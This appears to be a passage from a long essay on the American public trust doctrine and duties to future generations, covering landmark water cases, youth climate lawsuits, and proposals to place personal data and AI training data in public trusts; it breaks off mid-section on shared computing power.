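# The public trust doctrine and duties to future generations applied to catastrophic AI risk

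## How the public trust doctrine works

The public trust doctrine is a legal rule, best developed in the United States, under which government holds certain natural resources in trust for the public and may not treat them as ordinary property. The classic examples are navigable waters and the land beneath them. With some exceptions, a state therefore cannot sell the bed of a harbour to the highest bidder, the way it could sell a surplus office building. Since the 1970s, lawyers have tried to extend the rule to other resources and to derive from it a duty to people not yet born.

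The doctrine borrows its structure from the private trust, in which one person manages property for the benefit of another. The trustee is government, usually a US state acting through its legislature and agencies. The trust property, or res, is the resource itself. The beneficiaries are the public, including future generations in many formulations. The trustee owes them a fiduciary duty, meaning a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for their benefit. For most of the doctrine's history, this duty has limited alienation, which means selling or giving away the property or control over it. Courts enforce the duty when somebody sues. The public trust has no founding document to set its terms, as a private trust usually does, so much of the debate about the doctrine concerns where judges should find them. Proposals to apply the doctrine to artificial intelligence would expand the trust property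 to include data or computing power, or widen the duty to cover the dangers of AI systems.

### A harbour given away and taken back

The leading American case is *Illinois Central Railroad v. Illinois*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1892. In 1869 the Illinois legislature had granted the Illinois Central Railroad the bed of Lake Michigan off central Chicago, extending one mile out from the company's breakwater. The grant covered more than a thousand acres, which counsel put at three times the area of the outer harbour. The company could not sell the title or obstruct the harbour, and it had to pay the state a percentage of its gross receipts from the land. Justice Stephen Field, who wrote for the majority, thought the ban on resale mattered little because the company could lease the land for any period and renew the lease as it pleased.

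The legislature repealed the grant in 1873. Kearney and Merrill (2004), in *The Origins of the American Public Trust Doctrine*, drew on newspapers, company letters and legislative journals, and they attribute the repeal more to hostility towards railroads in general than to concern about the harbour. Crop prices had fallen, farmers blamed freight charges, and a rural protest campaign called the Granger Movement had made railroads its chief target. Stories of bribery added to the pressure for repeal. One former legislator put the price of a vote and influence in 1869 at $25 to $20,000. The House voted for repeal by 127 to 5 and the Senate by 31 to 11, and neither chamber offered another way to build the outer harbour that the 1869 act was meant to produce.

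The railroad argued that the repeal came too late. In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), the Supreme Court had held that the Constitution's ban on state laws that impair contracts prevented a legislature from revoking a completed land grant. Field answered that Illinois had never had the power to make this grant. He wrote that the state's title to the lake bed was "different in character" from its title to land meant for sale. The state held the bed in trust so that people could navigate, trade and fish, and it could no more abdicate that trust than its police powers, meaning its general authority to keep the peace and protect the public.

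Field allowed two exceptions. A state may grant parcels for wharves, docks and piers that improve the public's use of the water, and parcels whose loss does not substantially harm the public interest in what remains. Any larger grant is revocable, though he conceded that the state might owe the holder compensation for improvements.

Only seven members of the U.S. Supreme Court took part, because the Chief Justice had been counsel in the lower court and Justice Samuel Blatchford owned shares in the railroad. They split four to three. Justice George Shiras, for the dissenters, could not see how a grant's validity could depend on its size. If Illinois had the power to grant small parcels, he argued, then legislators should judge how much to grant and how much harm to the public to accept. He also pointed out that Illinois had asked the Court to confirm its right to dispose of the harbour "at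 its pleasure", an unusual request for a trustee to make. Field, for the majority, admitted that he could cite no earlier decision striking down a grant of this kind.

Field reasoned in part that a harbour's needs change over time, and that no legislature could give away or sell "the discretion of its successors" over it. This protects later generations indirectly, by keeping their representatives free to act, but it does not require those representatives to take any particular action. The case also did not test the rule against a government that wanted to keep its bargain, since Illinois was the party asking for the land back.

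### Sax and the failures of politics

Over the following decades, state courts extended the idea to lakes that people used for boating, skating and cutting ice, but it was little known and had no settled name. Joseph Sax's *The Public Trust Doctrine in Natural Resource Law* (1970) gave it a name and made it better known. Citizens had begun to sue the agencies that were supposed to protect the public interest, and Sax wanted to give them a legal theory.

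Sax set out three restrictions that lawyers often took the trust to impose:

- The property must stay available to the general public. Serving some public purpose is not enough.
- Government may not sell it, even for a fair price.
- Government must maintain it for particular kinds of use, either traditional ones such as navigation and fishing or ones that suit the nature of the resource. A lake should go on working as a lake.

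He did not find that courts applied these as absolute bans. He concluded from the cases, above all *Illinois Central*, that courts will view a government decision with "considerable skepticism" when it moves a resource from free general use to a narrower or private use.

Sax argued that judges should be sceptical of elected governments because the political process can favour private interests over the public. The people who each gain a little from a bay or a park are many and scattered, while the company that wants to build on it is organised and knows what it wants. The decision is often made at a hearing that few people attend because few have heard of it. *The Public Trust Doctrine Fifty Years After Sax* (Blumm and Schwartz, 2021) lists the warning signs he gave: a sale below market value for no obvious reason, an exclusive right for one private user, and a shift from diffuse public uses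 to narrow ones.

His remedy was modest. The court should send the decision back to a representative body and make that body decide in the open, but should not run the park itself. His model was *Gould v. Greylock Reservation Commission*, a 1966 Massachusetts case in which an agency wanted to lease about half of a 9,000-acre state reservation to a ski resort developer. Five citizens sued, and the state's highest court struck down the lease because no "plain and explicit legislation" allowed that use of the park. Legislators could still have passed such a law, but they would have had to do so openly.

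On this account, courts use the doctrine to repair the democratic process and then leave the decision to that process. This works best for people who can vote once they are alerted to an issue. It protects future generations less, because they cannot take part in the legislative process, however well hearings are publicized. Sax expected the doctrine to protect resources for them too, but to do that a court must do more than send a decision back for reconsideration.

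### From a ban on giveaways to a duty of supervision

The California Supreme Court went further in *National Audubon Society v. Superior Court* (1983), usually called the Mono Lake case. In 1940 state officials had given Los Angeles permits to divert almost all the water from four of the five streams that feed Mono Lake, a salt lake east of Yosemite. By the time of the lawsuit, the lake had lost about a third of its surface, and an island where gulls nested had become a peninsula that coyotes could reach.

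The state had granted rights to take water but had not sold the lake bed, so a rule that only barred giveaways would not have helped. Under the western law of prior appropriation, whoever first diverts a stream can keep taking the same amount more or less indefinitely. The court held that the trust limits these rights too, including rights to divert streams too small to navigate, if the diversions harm a navigable lake downstream. Officials must consider the trust whenever they allocate water, and must protect the public's uses where feasible. This duty continues after they issue a permit. The state may reopen an old allocation, and no user acquires a vested right to harm the trust.

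Under the holding, the state may still sometimes approve diversions that damage a lake, because cities need water. The judges did not set a water level for this lake. They objected that no official had ever weighed the damage, since the 1940 board believed it had no power to refuse the permits. That weighing took another eleven years, and in 1994 the state water board cut the city's diversions so that the lake could rise.

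In *A Short History of the Public Trust Doctrine*, Ryan (2020) describes a long shift from affirming the sovereign's authority over resources to recognising its responsibility to protect them for present and future generations. In the Mono Lake case, that responsibility required California to consider harm to the lake, keep it under review, and act where it reasonably could.

### Beneficiaries who do not exist yet

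Many judges and scholars have named future generations as beneficiaries of the public trust, and Pennsylvania's courts had to work out the financial consequences. Since 1971 the state constitution has described public natural resources as "the common property of all the people, including generations yet to come", and has made the state trustee of those resources, with a duty to conserve and maintain them. Around 2008 the state began leasing large tracts of its forests to companies drilling for shale gas, and legislators soon moved hundreds of millions of dollars of the proceeds into the general budget. The Pennsylvania Environmental Defense Foundation, an advocacy group, sued in *PEDF v. Commonwealth*.

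In 2017 the state supreme court held that royalties, the payments for gas taken out of the ground, were the proceeds of selling trust property. They therefore stayed in the trust, and the state could spend them only on conserving and maintaining the trust's resources. The court sent back to a lower court the question of whether other lease income, chiefly the bonuses companies paid on signing and their annual rents, also belonged to the trust.

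The lower court reasoned by analogy to private trusts, which often pay income to a widow for life and then pass the capital to the children. For such trusts, an old Pennsylvania statute treated one third of mineral-lease receipts as income and two thirds as capital. In 2019 the court applied the same split to lease receipts from the forests. It put the living generation in the widow's position, so legislators could spend a third of the money on that generation for any purpose they liked.

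The supreme court reversed in 2021. The majority held that the living and the unborn belong to one class of beneficiaries under the constitution and hold their interests at the same time, not in succession. The trustee must therefore be impartial between them, and nothing in the text entitles the living to take income from the trust first. All of the disputed money had to serve the purposes of the trust.

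This is about as concrete as the rights of future people have become in American trust law. The ruling did not stop the drilling, but it barred the present generation from paying its ordinary bills out of the proceeds. The judges also had the unusual advantage of an express constitutional text, property the state plainly owned, and traceable income.

### Disputed history, disputed politics

Supporters usually trace the doctrine to the *Institutes* of the emperor Justinian (533), which list air, running water, the sea and its shores as common to all. They then follow it through Magna Carta and the seventeenth-century English judge Matthew Hale to two American cases about oyster beds in New Jersey. The law professor James Huffman has long argued that much of this history is wrong, and that courts enlarging the doctrine have no tradition to support them.

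Blumm and Schwartz reply by citing recent work by Bruce Frier and by J.B. Ruhl and Thomas McGinn, which showed that Justinian's compilers were restating jurists of the second and third centuries and that Roman law treated the shore as public long before Justinian. Owners of seaside villas could not keep fishermen from the water. But this scholarship helps the doctrine's supporters less than they might like. Blumm and Schwartz acknowledge that it is unclear whether the Romans ever divided ownership between a trustee and beneficiaries, and Ruhl and McGinn suspect that air was on the list because catching birds was economically important.

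According to Kearney and Merrill, earlier English law gave the public an easement, a right to sail and fish over land that the sovereign could still sell. Field turned this into a ban on selling because he needed a way around the railroad's vested-rights argument. Kearney and Merrill find no clear precedent for the ban in English or Roman law. Public access to the water does seem to be ancient, but the rule that government cannot part with the property looks American and seems to date largely from 1892.

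The other criticism comes from public choice theory, which studies politicians, voters and lobbies as people pursuing their own interests. Sax's picture of scattered majorities and organised minorities is itself public choice reasoning, and critics have used the same reasoning against him. Kearney and Merrill found that the 1869 grant was more than a giveaway to the railroad. Chicago wanted a new harbour and a new depot, and legislators from the rest of Illinois preferred the railroad's bill because it would bring the state 7 per cent of the added earnings. The company mainly feared that a rival would get the harbour and cut off its existing piers, though Kearney and Merrill also conclude that it probably paid bribes. Some of the Chicagoans who invoked a public trust in the lake were wealthy residents of Michigan Avenue protecting their view. Organised minorities can use litigation as easily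 as lobbying. Huffman objects that the doctrine lets "non-democratic courts" overrule legislatures that are at least democratic in theory.

Defenders answer that courts mostly do what Sax recommended and return the decision to elected bodies. Blumm adds that the doctrine is more compatible with private property than its critics suggest. His example is a 1980 California ruling on tidelands along San Francisco Bay that the state had sold a century before. The court freed the plots that owners had already filled and built on from the trust, but kept the rest subject to it. Richard Lazarus, a critic who questioned environmentalists' use of the doctrine in the 1980s, later acknowledged significant shortcomings in that early work in *Judicial Missteps, Legislative Dysfunction, and the Public Trust Doctrine* (2015).

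The defenders' reply works for *Gould* but is weaker for Mono Lake and weaker still for Pennsylvania, where judges told elected officials what they could not do with the money. Huffman also has a point that courts have largely declined Sax's invitation. By Blumm and Schwartz's count, 47 cases and more than 1,100 law review articles had cited Sax's 1970 article by 2020. But a few courts that accepted the invitation, including California's and Hawaii's, changed how whole states manage water.

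### Where the law comes from, and whom it binds

The dispute over history matters because the doctrine's source determines who can abolish it. Ryan describes it as part of common law, of constitutional law, and perhaps of sovereign authority itself. If it is common law, which judges build up case by case, a legislature can override it by statute. Idaho's did so for water rights, refusing the kind of balancing that California requires. If it is in a constitution, as in Pennsylvania, only an amendment can remove it. If it is inherent in sovereign authority, no legislature can repeal it. Field's comparison with the police power supports this last view, which advocates for future generations tend to favour, though it is the hardest of the three to prove from a text.

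Another question is whether the trust binds the federal government or only the states. In *PPL Montana v. Montana* (2012), Montana had demanded rent from a power company for the riverbeds under its dams. A unanimous Supreme Court held that federal law determines who took title to a riverbed at statehood, and that Montana's courts had misapplied the test. Montana had warned that losing would undermine the public trust. Justice Anthony Kennedy replied that the trust was a separate matter governed by state law, and that each state determines how far it reaches over the waters within its borders.

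The case was about title, so the Court did not need that remark to decide it. Blumm and Schwartz read it narrowly, as a reminder that states may extend the trust to waters whose beds they do not own, with no bearing on the federal government's duties. They point to *Shively v. Bowlby* (1894), where the Court described the United States as holding tidelands in trust for future states. Kearney and Merrill, who are not enthusiasts for the doctrine, think a federal basis for it is at least not frivolous if it is limited to land under navigable water. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., read the Supreme Court's remarks more broadly when it rejected a suit over greenhouse gases, treating the doctrine as purely a matter of state law. Blumm and Schaffer (2015) called that opinion "unreflective" in *The Federal Public Trust Doctrine*.

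## Climate lawsuits as a test of duties to future generations

The greenhouse gas suit that the Washington appeals court rejected was part of a campaign by young Americans who wanted courts to treat the atmosphere as a public trust, much as Justice Field had treated Chicago's harbour. Mary Christina Wood, a law professor at the University of Oregon, developed the campaign's legal theory. In *Advancing the Sovereign Trust of Government to Safeguard the Environment*, Wood (2009) argued that environmental statutes had failed because agencies used them to permit the damage that legislators had wanted to prevent. She proposed that the government's duties under the public trust should override the agencies' discretion to issue those permits.

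### The atmosphere as trust property

Wood's premise is that every sovereign government is a trustee of the natural resources its society needs to survive, and those needs change over time. Everyone now needs a stable climate, just as nineteenth-century Chicago needed its harbour, so the atmosphere belongs in the trust too.

No single government controls the atmosphere, so Wood borrows the property rule of cotenancy, which governs people who own something together. Each co-owner may use the property but may not ruin it. On her account, states and nations are cotenant trustees of one atmosphere, so a government cannot excuse itself by pointing out that most emissions come from elsewhere.

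The trustee has a duty to prevent substantial impairment of the property and to restore what it has already let others damage. A government therefore breaches this duty by doing nothing, as well as by giving the property away.

Under the proposed remedy, judges would order the government to write a plan for cutting emissions, then check its results against what climate scientists say is necessary. The government would choose the policies, such as wind farms or carbon taxes. *Securing Ecology “Capable of Sustaining Human Life”* (Wood 2024) puts the necessary cut at 45 per cent of global emissions by 2030. The number is supposed to make the duty enforceable, since a judge can compare total emissions with a target without designing an energy system. Most of the litigation has depended on whether judges can in fact enforce the duty this way.

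Our Children's Trust, a non-profit law firm in Oregon, began testing the theory in 2011 with a wave of lawsuits and petitions to state agencies on behalf of young people. Its public trust claims have since reached the federal government and all fifty states, according to *Climate Justice and the Public Trust* (2022).

In *Kanuk v. Department of Natural Resources*, six children sued to make Alaska cut carbon dioxide emissions by at least 6 per cent a year until 2050 and publish an annual account of them. They also asked for a declaration that the atmosphere is trust property. *The Public Trust Doctrine and the Climate Crisis* (Regalia, 2021) recounts that the state supreme court held in 2014 that the children had the right to sue, and called it perverse to turn injured people away because everyone else was injured too. But the court would not rule on the 6 per cent, because that first required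 a policy choice that was not for judges to make. It said the request for a declaration did raise a proper legal question, but dismissed that claim too, on the ground that deciding it would be imprudent.

### Juliana v. United States

The campaign's main federal case, *Juliana v. United States*, began in 2015. The plaintiffs were 21 children and young adults, an environmental group, and the climate scientist James Hansen, who appeared as guardian for future generations. They wanted a court to order the federal government to prepare a plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions and draw down excess carbon dioxide. They relied on the public trust doctrine and on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the federal government to deprive people of life, liberty or property without due process of law.

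In November 2016 Judge Ann Aiken, of the federal trial court in Oregon, refused to dismiss the case. She recognised a constitutional right to a climate system capable of sustaining human life. She also held that the federal government is a trustee and that *PPL Montana* did not prevent this conclusion. She did not decide whether the atmosphere is trust property, because the plaintiffs had also complained of damage to the territorial sea, the strip of ocean along the coast, which greenhouse gases warm and acidify. The campaign's best trust-law result in federal court therefore depended on one of the most traditional kinds of trust property.

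The case never reached trial. The government appealed repeatedly, and in January 2020 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one against the plaintiffs. The majority decided the case on standing, the right to sue. In federal court, standing requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court order could remedy. Lawyers call the last requirement redressability.

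The majority accepted the first two, injury and causation. They found that climate change injured everybody, but that some of these plaintiffs had suffered in particular ways. One had left her home because of water shortages, and another had repeatedly evacuated his because of floods. The judges also thought the plaintiffs had enough evidence for a trial on whether federal subsidies and drilling leases were a substantial factor in their injuries.

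Redressability required that an order be likely to repair the injury and that the court have the power to issue it. The majority was sceptical about the first requirement, because the plaintiffs' own experts said that ending federal support for fossil fuels would not be enough without a transformation of the energy system. But it based its decision on the second. Judge Andrew Hurwitz wrote that any effective plan would require "a host of complex policy decisions" that belong to Congress and the president. A judge could order officials to write a plan, but would then have to decide, possibly for decades, whether the plan was good enough. The majority said it reached this result reluctantly, and it did not rule on the public trust claim.

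The plaintiffs then dropped the plan and asked only for a declaration that the government was violating their rights. Aiken let the amended case proceed in 2023. In May 2024 another Ninth Circuit panel ordered her to dismiss it, because the 2020 ruling had already held that a declaration alone would not repair the injuries. In March 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The refusal set no precedent, but it left the plaintiffs without a trial after almost ten years.

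### Judge Staton's dissent

Judge Josephine Staton, the third member of the 2020 panel, thought her colleagues had misdescribed the case as a request for the court to run energy policy. In her view, the case concerned a government that accepted the evidence of an approaching calamity yet claimed an unreviewable power to make it worse. She compared this to officials switching off the country's only defences while an asteroid headed for Earth.

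Her central claim is that the Constitution does not permit the nation's wilful destruction. She infers this from the document's structure and purpose, since no clause states it. The preamble includes securing liberty for posterity among the Constitution's aims, and Abraham Lincoln argued against secession by saying that every national government is implicitly meant to last. If the Constitution creates a nation that is supposed to endure, officials cannot have the authority to end it knowingly.

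Staton defined the right narrowly. It applies only when the government's conduct threatens the country's existence, so it does not guarantee a clean environment or require judges to find the best level of pollution. This narrowness also helps her argument on redressability. If warming will pass a point of no return, an order that only delays that point has some value, so a court can give the plaintiffs a remedy without solving climate change. She added that judges have managed long and messy remedies before, in desegregating schools and reforming prisons.

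Staton's argument does not depend on trust property. In principle it covers any danger grave enough to end the nation, so someone could make a comparable claim about nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or AI. But *Juliana* was an unusually favourable case for it. The government did not seriously dispute the science, which made it easier to call the destruction wilful, and the government itself had leased land for fossil fuel extraction and subsidised the fuel. A court would have to extend the principle much further where experts disagree about whether a danger is real, or where officials have only failed to restrain private companies. Staton was in the minority, so no court has to follow her reasoning.

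### What the state courts did

State courts do not have to apply the federal rules of standing, so they have more often reached the merits. The Oregon Supreme Court did so in *Chernaik v. Brown* in October 2020, after eight years of litigation. It ruled six to one against two young plaintiffs who relied on the common law public trust doctrine. One of them, Kelsey Juliana, was also the lead plaintiff in the federal case.

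The plaintiffs proposed that the trust cover any resource that is hard to possess or improve and has great public value. The majority objected that almost every natural resource would pass this test, and it kept the atmosphere, fish and wildlife out of the trust. It also held that the state has no affirmative duty to protect even the waters already in the trust. This second holding hurts Wood's theory more, because it allows the state to let a lake dry up even though the state may not give the lake away. Chief Justice Martha Walters, dissenting, thought the doctrine existed to secure the public's use of these resources now and in the future.

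*Trust Issues* (2022), a commentary on the case, finds that most states share Oregon's view of the trust as a limit on government, while a minority, including Hawaii, impose a duty to act. It also doubts that the analogy with private trusts works for climate change. A trustee of a failing investment fund should sell the bad shares, but a trustee of the atmosphere has to do something more like taking over fifty companies, replacing their managers, and working with other trustees to reinvent the business. The commentary's other objection, which seems to apply to existential threats generally, is that when human survival is at risk, the public is both the beneficiary and the thing in need of protection, a situation trust law was not designed for.

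Montana's constitution guarantees a "clean and healthful environment" for present and future generations, but state law forbade officials to consider greenhouse gases when they reviewed projects such as coal mines. In *Held v. Montana*, sixteen young people challenged that law and won after a trial in 2023, and the state supreme court affirmed the result in December 2024. The constitutional right includes a stable climate system, as Drugmand (2026) notes in *Youth Launch New Legal Challenge Against Trump's EPA*. The plaintiffs won on the basis of this right rather than a common law trust. The relief was modest, since officials may no longer ignore emissions but no judge ordered them to reduce any.

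The plaintiffs in *Navahine v. Hawaiʻi Department of Transportation* got much more through a settlement. Thirteen young people sued the state's transport department under two provisions of Hawaii's constitution, the public trust and the right to a clean and healthful environment. A judge refused to dismiss the case in 2023, and the state settled in June 2024, days before trial. It promised a plan to bring emissions from ground transport and from sea and air travel between the islands to zero by 2045, and the court kept jurisdiction to resolve disputes along the way.

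This is close to the remedy Wood had in mind. The obstacle that stopped *Juliana* mattered less here because the government agreed to the plan, so no judge had to impose one. For the same reason, the settlement does not show that a court could force an unwilling state to do the same.

These results track the legal basis of the claims fairly closely. Plaintiffs who relied on an unwritten trust lost, and those who could point to an environmental right in a state constitution did better. But *Breakthrough Climate Constitutionalism?* finds that only a handful of narrowly focused state constitutional cases had clearly succeeded before 2024. Wood worries that if people in Pennsylvania have these rights because their constitution lists them, a judge may conclude that people in Oregon have none. She insists that the trust is inherent in government and that written provisions only confirm it, but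 few judges have accepted this in a climate case.

### Who may speak for the unborn

In the best-known lawsuit on behalf of future generations, *Oposa v. Factoran* (1993), children asked the Philippine courts to cancel timber licences and stop further logging. They sued for themselves, others of their generation and generations to come, and the Philippine Supreme Court allowed them to represent all three. The court relied on "intergenerational responsibility" and the constitutional right to a balanced and healthful ecology, not on the American public trust doctrine.

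*Oposa* allowed children to sue on behalf of future generations, but the ruling revived a suit that a lower court had dismissed and did not itself cancel any licences. The children could also have sued on their own behalf, so representing the unborn may have made little practical difference.

Other courts have protected future people without giving them rights. Germany's constitutional court held in *Neubauer* (2021) that future generations do not yet hold fundamental rights, but that the state has an objective duty to protect the conditions they will live in. The claimants won because the climate law pushed so much of the burden of cutting emissions past 2030 that it threatened their own later freedom. Pinto e Netto (2026) defends this restraint in *Resisting the Allure of Future Generations’ “Rights”*, arguing that judges cannot treat future generations as present rights-holders because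 nobody can identify their members or specify what each could claim.

American federal courts reach a similar result through standing. A person who does not yet exist cannot show a particular injury, and the *Juliana* majority looked for injury among the living plaintiffs. Children are good stand-ins for the unborn when a harm builds up over the children's lifetimes, as it does with climate change, but much less useful when the harm will begin after everyone now alive has died.

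### A narrower set of claims

After *Juliana*, the lawyers tried to design a suit in which a federal court could grant a remedy. In *Lighthiser v. Trump*, 22 young people challenged three 2025 executive orders that promote fossil fuels. They relied on constitutional rights to life and liberty and argued that the president had exceeded his legal authority, rather than basing the case on the public trust. They asked the court to stop the government from carrying out the orders, not to require a plan. Public Justice's *Opening Brief* (2026) for the plaintiffs argued that this injunction was workable.

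*Federal Court Dismisses Youth Climate Lawsuit Challenging Trump Executive Orders* (Drew, 2026) reports that a trial judge in Montana "reluctantly" dismissed the case in 2025. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Lighthiser v. Trump* (2026), an unpublished ruling of 2 June. The three judges found the causal link too speculative because agencies act for many reasons, so nobody could say which permits and rule changes would result from the executive orders. Agencies could also often do the same things under other laws. That undermined redressability as well, since blocking the orders might change little.

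The judges thought the proposed injunction had the same defect as the plan in *Juliana*. A court would have to decide which of "an untold number" of government actions carried out the orders, and perhaps examine officials' motives each time. The trial judge had predicted hearings lasting the rest of the participants' lives. The 2026 ruling leaves the plaintiffs in a weaker position than *Juliana* did in one respect, because the court rejected causation and did not reach injury. In 2020 it had accepted injury and found enough evidence of causation for a trial.

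The plaintiffs asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, but the panel refused on 10 August. Clark (2026), in *Appeals court rejects youth-led challenge of Trump energy orders*, reports that no active judge on the court had asked for a rehearing. The refusal added no legal reasoning, but it suggests that the plaintiffs had little support on the wider court.

Our Children's Trust's *Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals Dismisses the Case* (2026) objected that the June ruling forces young people to fight the government's energy policy one agency action at a time. In November the group's lawyers challenged one such action in *Lighthiser v. EPA*. The 21 petitioners, aged 1 to 27 and including 16 from the earlier case, asked the federal appeals court in Washington to overturn the Environmental Protection Agency's repeal of most of a 2024 rule limiting carbon emissions from existing coal plants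 and new gas plants. Drugmand reports that the petitioners again rely on rights to life and liberty.

This case is much easier to remedy, because a court can set aside one repeal without supervising energy policy. But winning it would also achieve less. Our Children's Trust estimates that the repeal will add more carbon dioxide each year than California's energy use produces, which is a lot for one rule but only part of what the *Juliana* plaintiffs wanted to stop.

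### Does the doctrine change outcomes?

Climate change is a hard and perhaps unfair test for a doctrine about harbours. Regalia studied how the public trust doctrine performs in ordinary water disputes. His team searched state court decisions from the previous sixty years. He says the search covered thirty states, but he lists only 24. The team read 288 cases that mentioned the doctrine and sorted them by how the court treated it.

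Courts used the trust to change a water allocation or otherwise protect a water resource in 52 cases, and to strike down legislation in 10. Regalia counts these 62 cases, 21.5 per cent of the total, as successes. In 91 cases the court held that the trust did not protect the use in question, and in 99 it mentioned the doctrine without applying it. Another 14 failed on standing or similar grounds.

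Regalia does not present this as a rigorous empirical study, and the percentage has limitations. His team left out California because scholars had already written so much about it, and his list also omits Hawaii and Pennsylvania, so it lacks several of the states with the strongest doctrines. The cases he counts as successes include rulings that opened New Jersey beaches to visitors, which is not conservation, and a Montana ruling that struck down a law for giving the public too much access to private riverbanks. Reported decisions also don't show when an agency refused a permit because it feared a lawsuit.

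Including California might not have changed the conclusion much. *Trust Issues* cites a 2012 study by Dave Owen, which found that in the three decades after the Mono Lake ruling, no California court had ordered anyone to do anything on public trust grounds. A state agency ordered the cut in Los Angeles's water diversions. If the doctrine works, it may work mainly by changing what officials think they have to consider.

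A proposal published in 2026 would replace the public trust with a constructive trust, an established remedy in private law. When someone holds property that it would be unjust for them to keep, a court can declare that they hold it for the person with the better claim, even if nobody intended to create a trust. In environmental cases, the remedy would apply to gains that companies or governments made by harming future people.

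The case for using a constructive trust instead is that the public trust is weak as a trust. Some countries do not recognise it; Canada's Federal Court of Appeal refused to in *La Rose*, another youth climate case. Where it exists, courts tend to issue declarations and seldom make the trustee account for property. The public also seems to be the trust's founder, its beneficiary and, acting through the state, its trustee, although trust law normally separates ownership from benefit. A constructive trust attaches to particular assets and is already familiar to judges in many legal systems.

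A remedy that takes away a defendant's gains would suit cases like the Pennsylvania gas royalties, where somebody has made money and a court can trace it. It is less suited to preventing harm, because it applies after the defendant has made the money. The threat of losing future profits might deter some conduct, but a court would still need to decide who may claim on behalf of people who do not yet exist.

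Supporters of the climate suits answer that court judgments are the wrong measure of success. Ryan (2025) finds that success in states with express environmental or trust provisions has prompted activists to seek similar provisions elsewhere and that the litigation has drawn more people into politics. *Navahine* produced a plan without a judgment. Despite his doubts, Regalia thinks other judges could still follow the example of Aiken's 2016 ruling.

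Lawsuits can also do indirect harm, because courts can cite a loss against later plaintiffs. In 2026 the Ninth Circuit relied on *Juliana* to reject two suits by young plaintiffs, first *G.B. v. EPA* and then *Lighthiser*. *Chernaik* was used against plaintiffs in an ordinary water case. In 2021 the Iowa Supreme Court cited it in holding that the state has no affirmative duty under the public trust to protect rivers from nitrogen and phosphorus pollution.

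## Data and computing power as trust property

The test that troubled Oregon's judges lets in almost every natural resource. A legislature can avoid that problem by creating a trust itself and listing what it covers. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, proposed in *The Public Trust in Data* (2021) that cities and states do this for their residents' personal data. He writes about privacy and inequality, not catastrophic AI risk, but he explains in some detail how a government could place in trust a resource that technology companies depend on.

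### Why data might belong in a trust

Phones, social networks and street sensors record what people do minute by minute, and companies combine the records to predict and influence behaviour. Huq argues that a few firms take most of the gains while the public suffers the harms, including lost privacy, exploitation of workers and damage to democracy. He thinks the usual remedies address only part of the problem. Individual property rights in data depend on people being able to keep track of their own records, and breaking up the large companies might leave several smaller ones doing the same things.

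Huq's main argument for a trust is that personal data, like a navigable river, is worth most when it is left undivided. The record of one taxi ride has almost no value, but the records of millions of rides can predict traffic. Millions of people produced those records together without planning to, so Huq adapts John Locke's theory that labour creates ownership to argue that they have a collective claim to the result. The records also last for generations, and a few organised companies face a scattered public, the same imbalance that worried Sax.

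Huq presents the proposal as a "proof of concept" and cites no court that has held data to be trust property.

### From ordinance to lawsuit

Suppose a city wants a trust over the location data that ride-hailing companies collect on its streets. Under Huq's plan, the city would pass an ordinance that gives it legal title to the data and makes the public the beneficial owner, meaning the party entitled to the benefit. The ordinance would also define the data, perhaps as the time, route and end points of every trip. Huq thinks a city has a better claim to its residents' data than to its visitors', but the two are hard enough to tell apart that the trust might cover both.

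Huq wants the companies to keep the records on their own servers, because a government that stored everybody's movements could misuse them. The city would exercise its ownership by setting the terms on which companies use the data. It could charge a fee or take a share of profits, and spend the money on residents. It could forbid some uses, such as training facial recognition systems on street images. It could also ask for something useful in return, such as proof that an app's recommended routes reduce traffic and pollution.

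If a company then sold trip histories to a data broker in violation of those terms, an official called the data trustee, who might be the state attorney general, would intervene. The trustee could demand an account of where the data went, ask a court to stop the sales, recover the data from the buyer and seek a fine. In an extreme case, the trustee could ask the court to dissolve the company.

The city might also be at fault, for example by licensing the data to a favoured company on easy terms. Residents could then sue. State courts have let citizens enforce public trusts without showing any special injury, and Huq would have judges examine the city's reasons closely, as courts in Hawaii and California do in water cases.

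Some cities already require companies to share data with the government. Since 2019 New York has made Uber and Lyft report the time, place, route and fare of each trip, along with the driver's pay, and it uses the reports to study traffic and enforce a minimum wage. But New York did not make the data city or public property, so this is still ordinary regulation rather than a public trust.

Huq's plan has at least two weaknesses. He says officials need no access to the data, but he also suggests giving exclusive access to a trustee, who would be an official. He also values the trust because it would bind later governments. But he prefers to start with cities because Congress is gridlocked, and a trust is easiest to undo there because a council can usually repeal its own ordinance. A constitutional provision like Pennsylvania's would last longer.

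### A national trust over training data

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposed a national trust that would control AI developers' access to two kinds of training data. One is the text and images that developers collect from the internet. The other is human feedback, meaning the rankings and sample answers that people provide to improve a model's behaviour. The rules would apply mainly to companies selling large general-purpose models and would largely exempt academic research.

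The companies would pay a percentage of their revenue from these models. Money from an image generator might go to a fund for artists, much as Canada gives its musicians the proceeds of a levy on cassettes and CDs. As models took over more kinds of work, the revenue would grow and the funds could support more people.

The main difficulty is getting companies to buy from the trust, since they can copy the internet themselves. Chan and colleagues think a ban on copying is infeasible because archivists and researchers also need to copy it. They suggest either a law requiring commercial models to have the trust's authorisation or a voluntary label like Fair Trade.

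The trust would also have to check that a developer trained only on the trust's data. It could hide pairs of inputs and outputs in the dataset, then test whether the finished model had learned them. A developer could pass that test by adding its own data to the trust's. So the trust would demand saved copies of the model from different points in training and rerun some of the steps between them. Nobody had proved that such spot checks would catch every faked training history.

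The trustee would be a separate board rather than the government. Chan and colleagues want it to be as independent of ministers as a central bank, with a fiduciary duty to the public. Its powers would come from new legislation and from contracts with developers, so it would not need the public trust doctrine. The board would report regularly to the legislature, but Chan and colleagues leave most other governance questions for later, including who could sue it.

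There is little sign that anyone has built such a trust. As of 2023, Chan and colleagues knew of no attempt. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) surveys how communities share AI resources, and its only example of a data trust is an academic proposal from 2019. It also reports that rights holders have been restricting the use of their work for AI training, which leaves less open data. A trust may also be losing its bargaining power. Chan and colleagues warned that this would happen as developers trained on text generated by other models, and they advised governments to act early.

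### Shared computing power

Garrido-Merchán sorts shared AI resources into ten types, using the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities manage fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. In her sense of the word, a commons is a resource whose users make the rules together. Several of his types involve compute:

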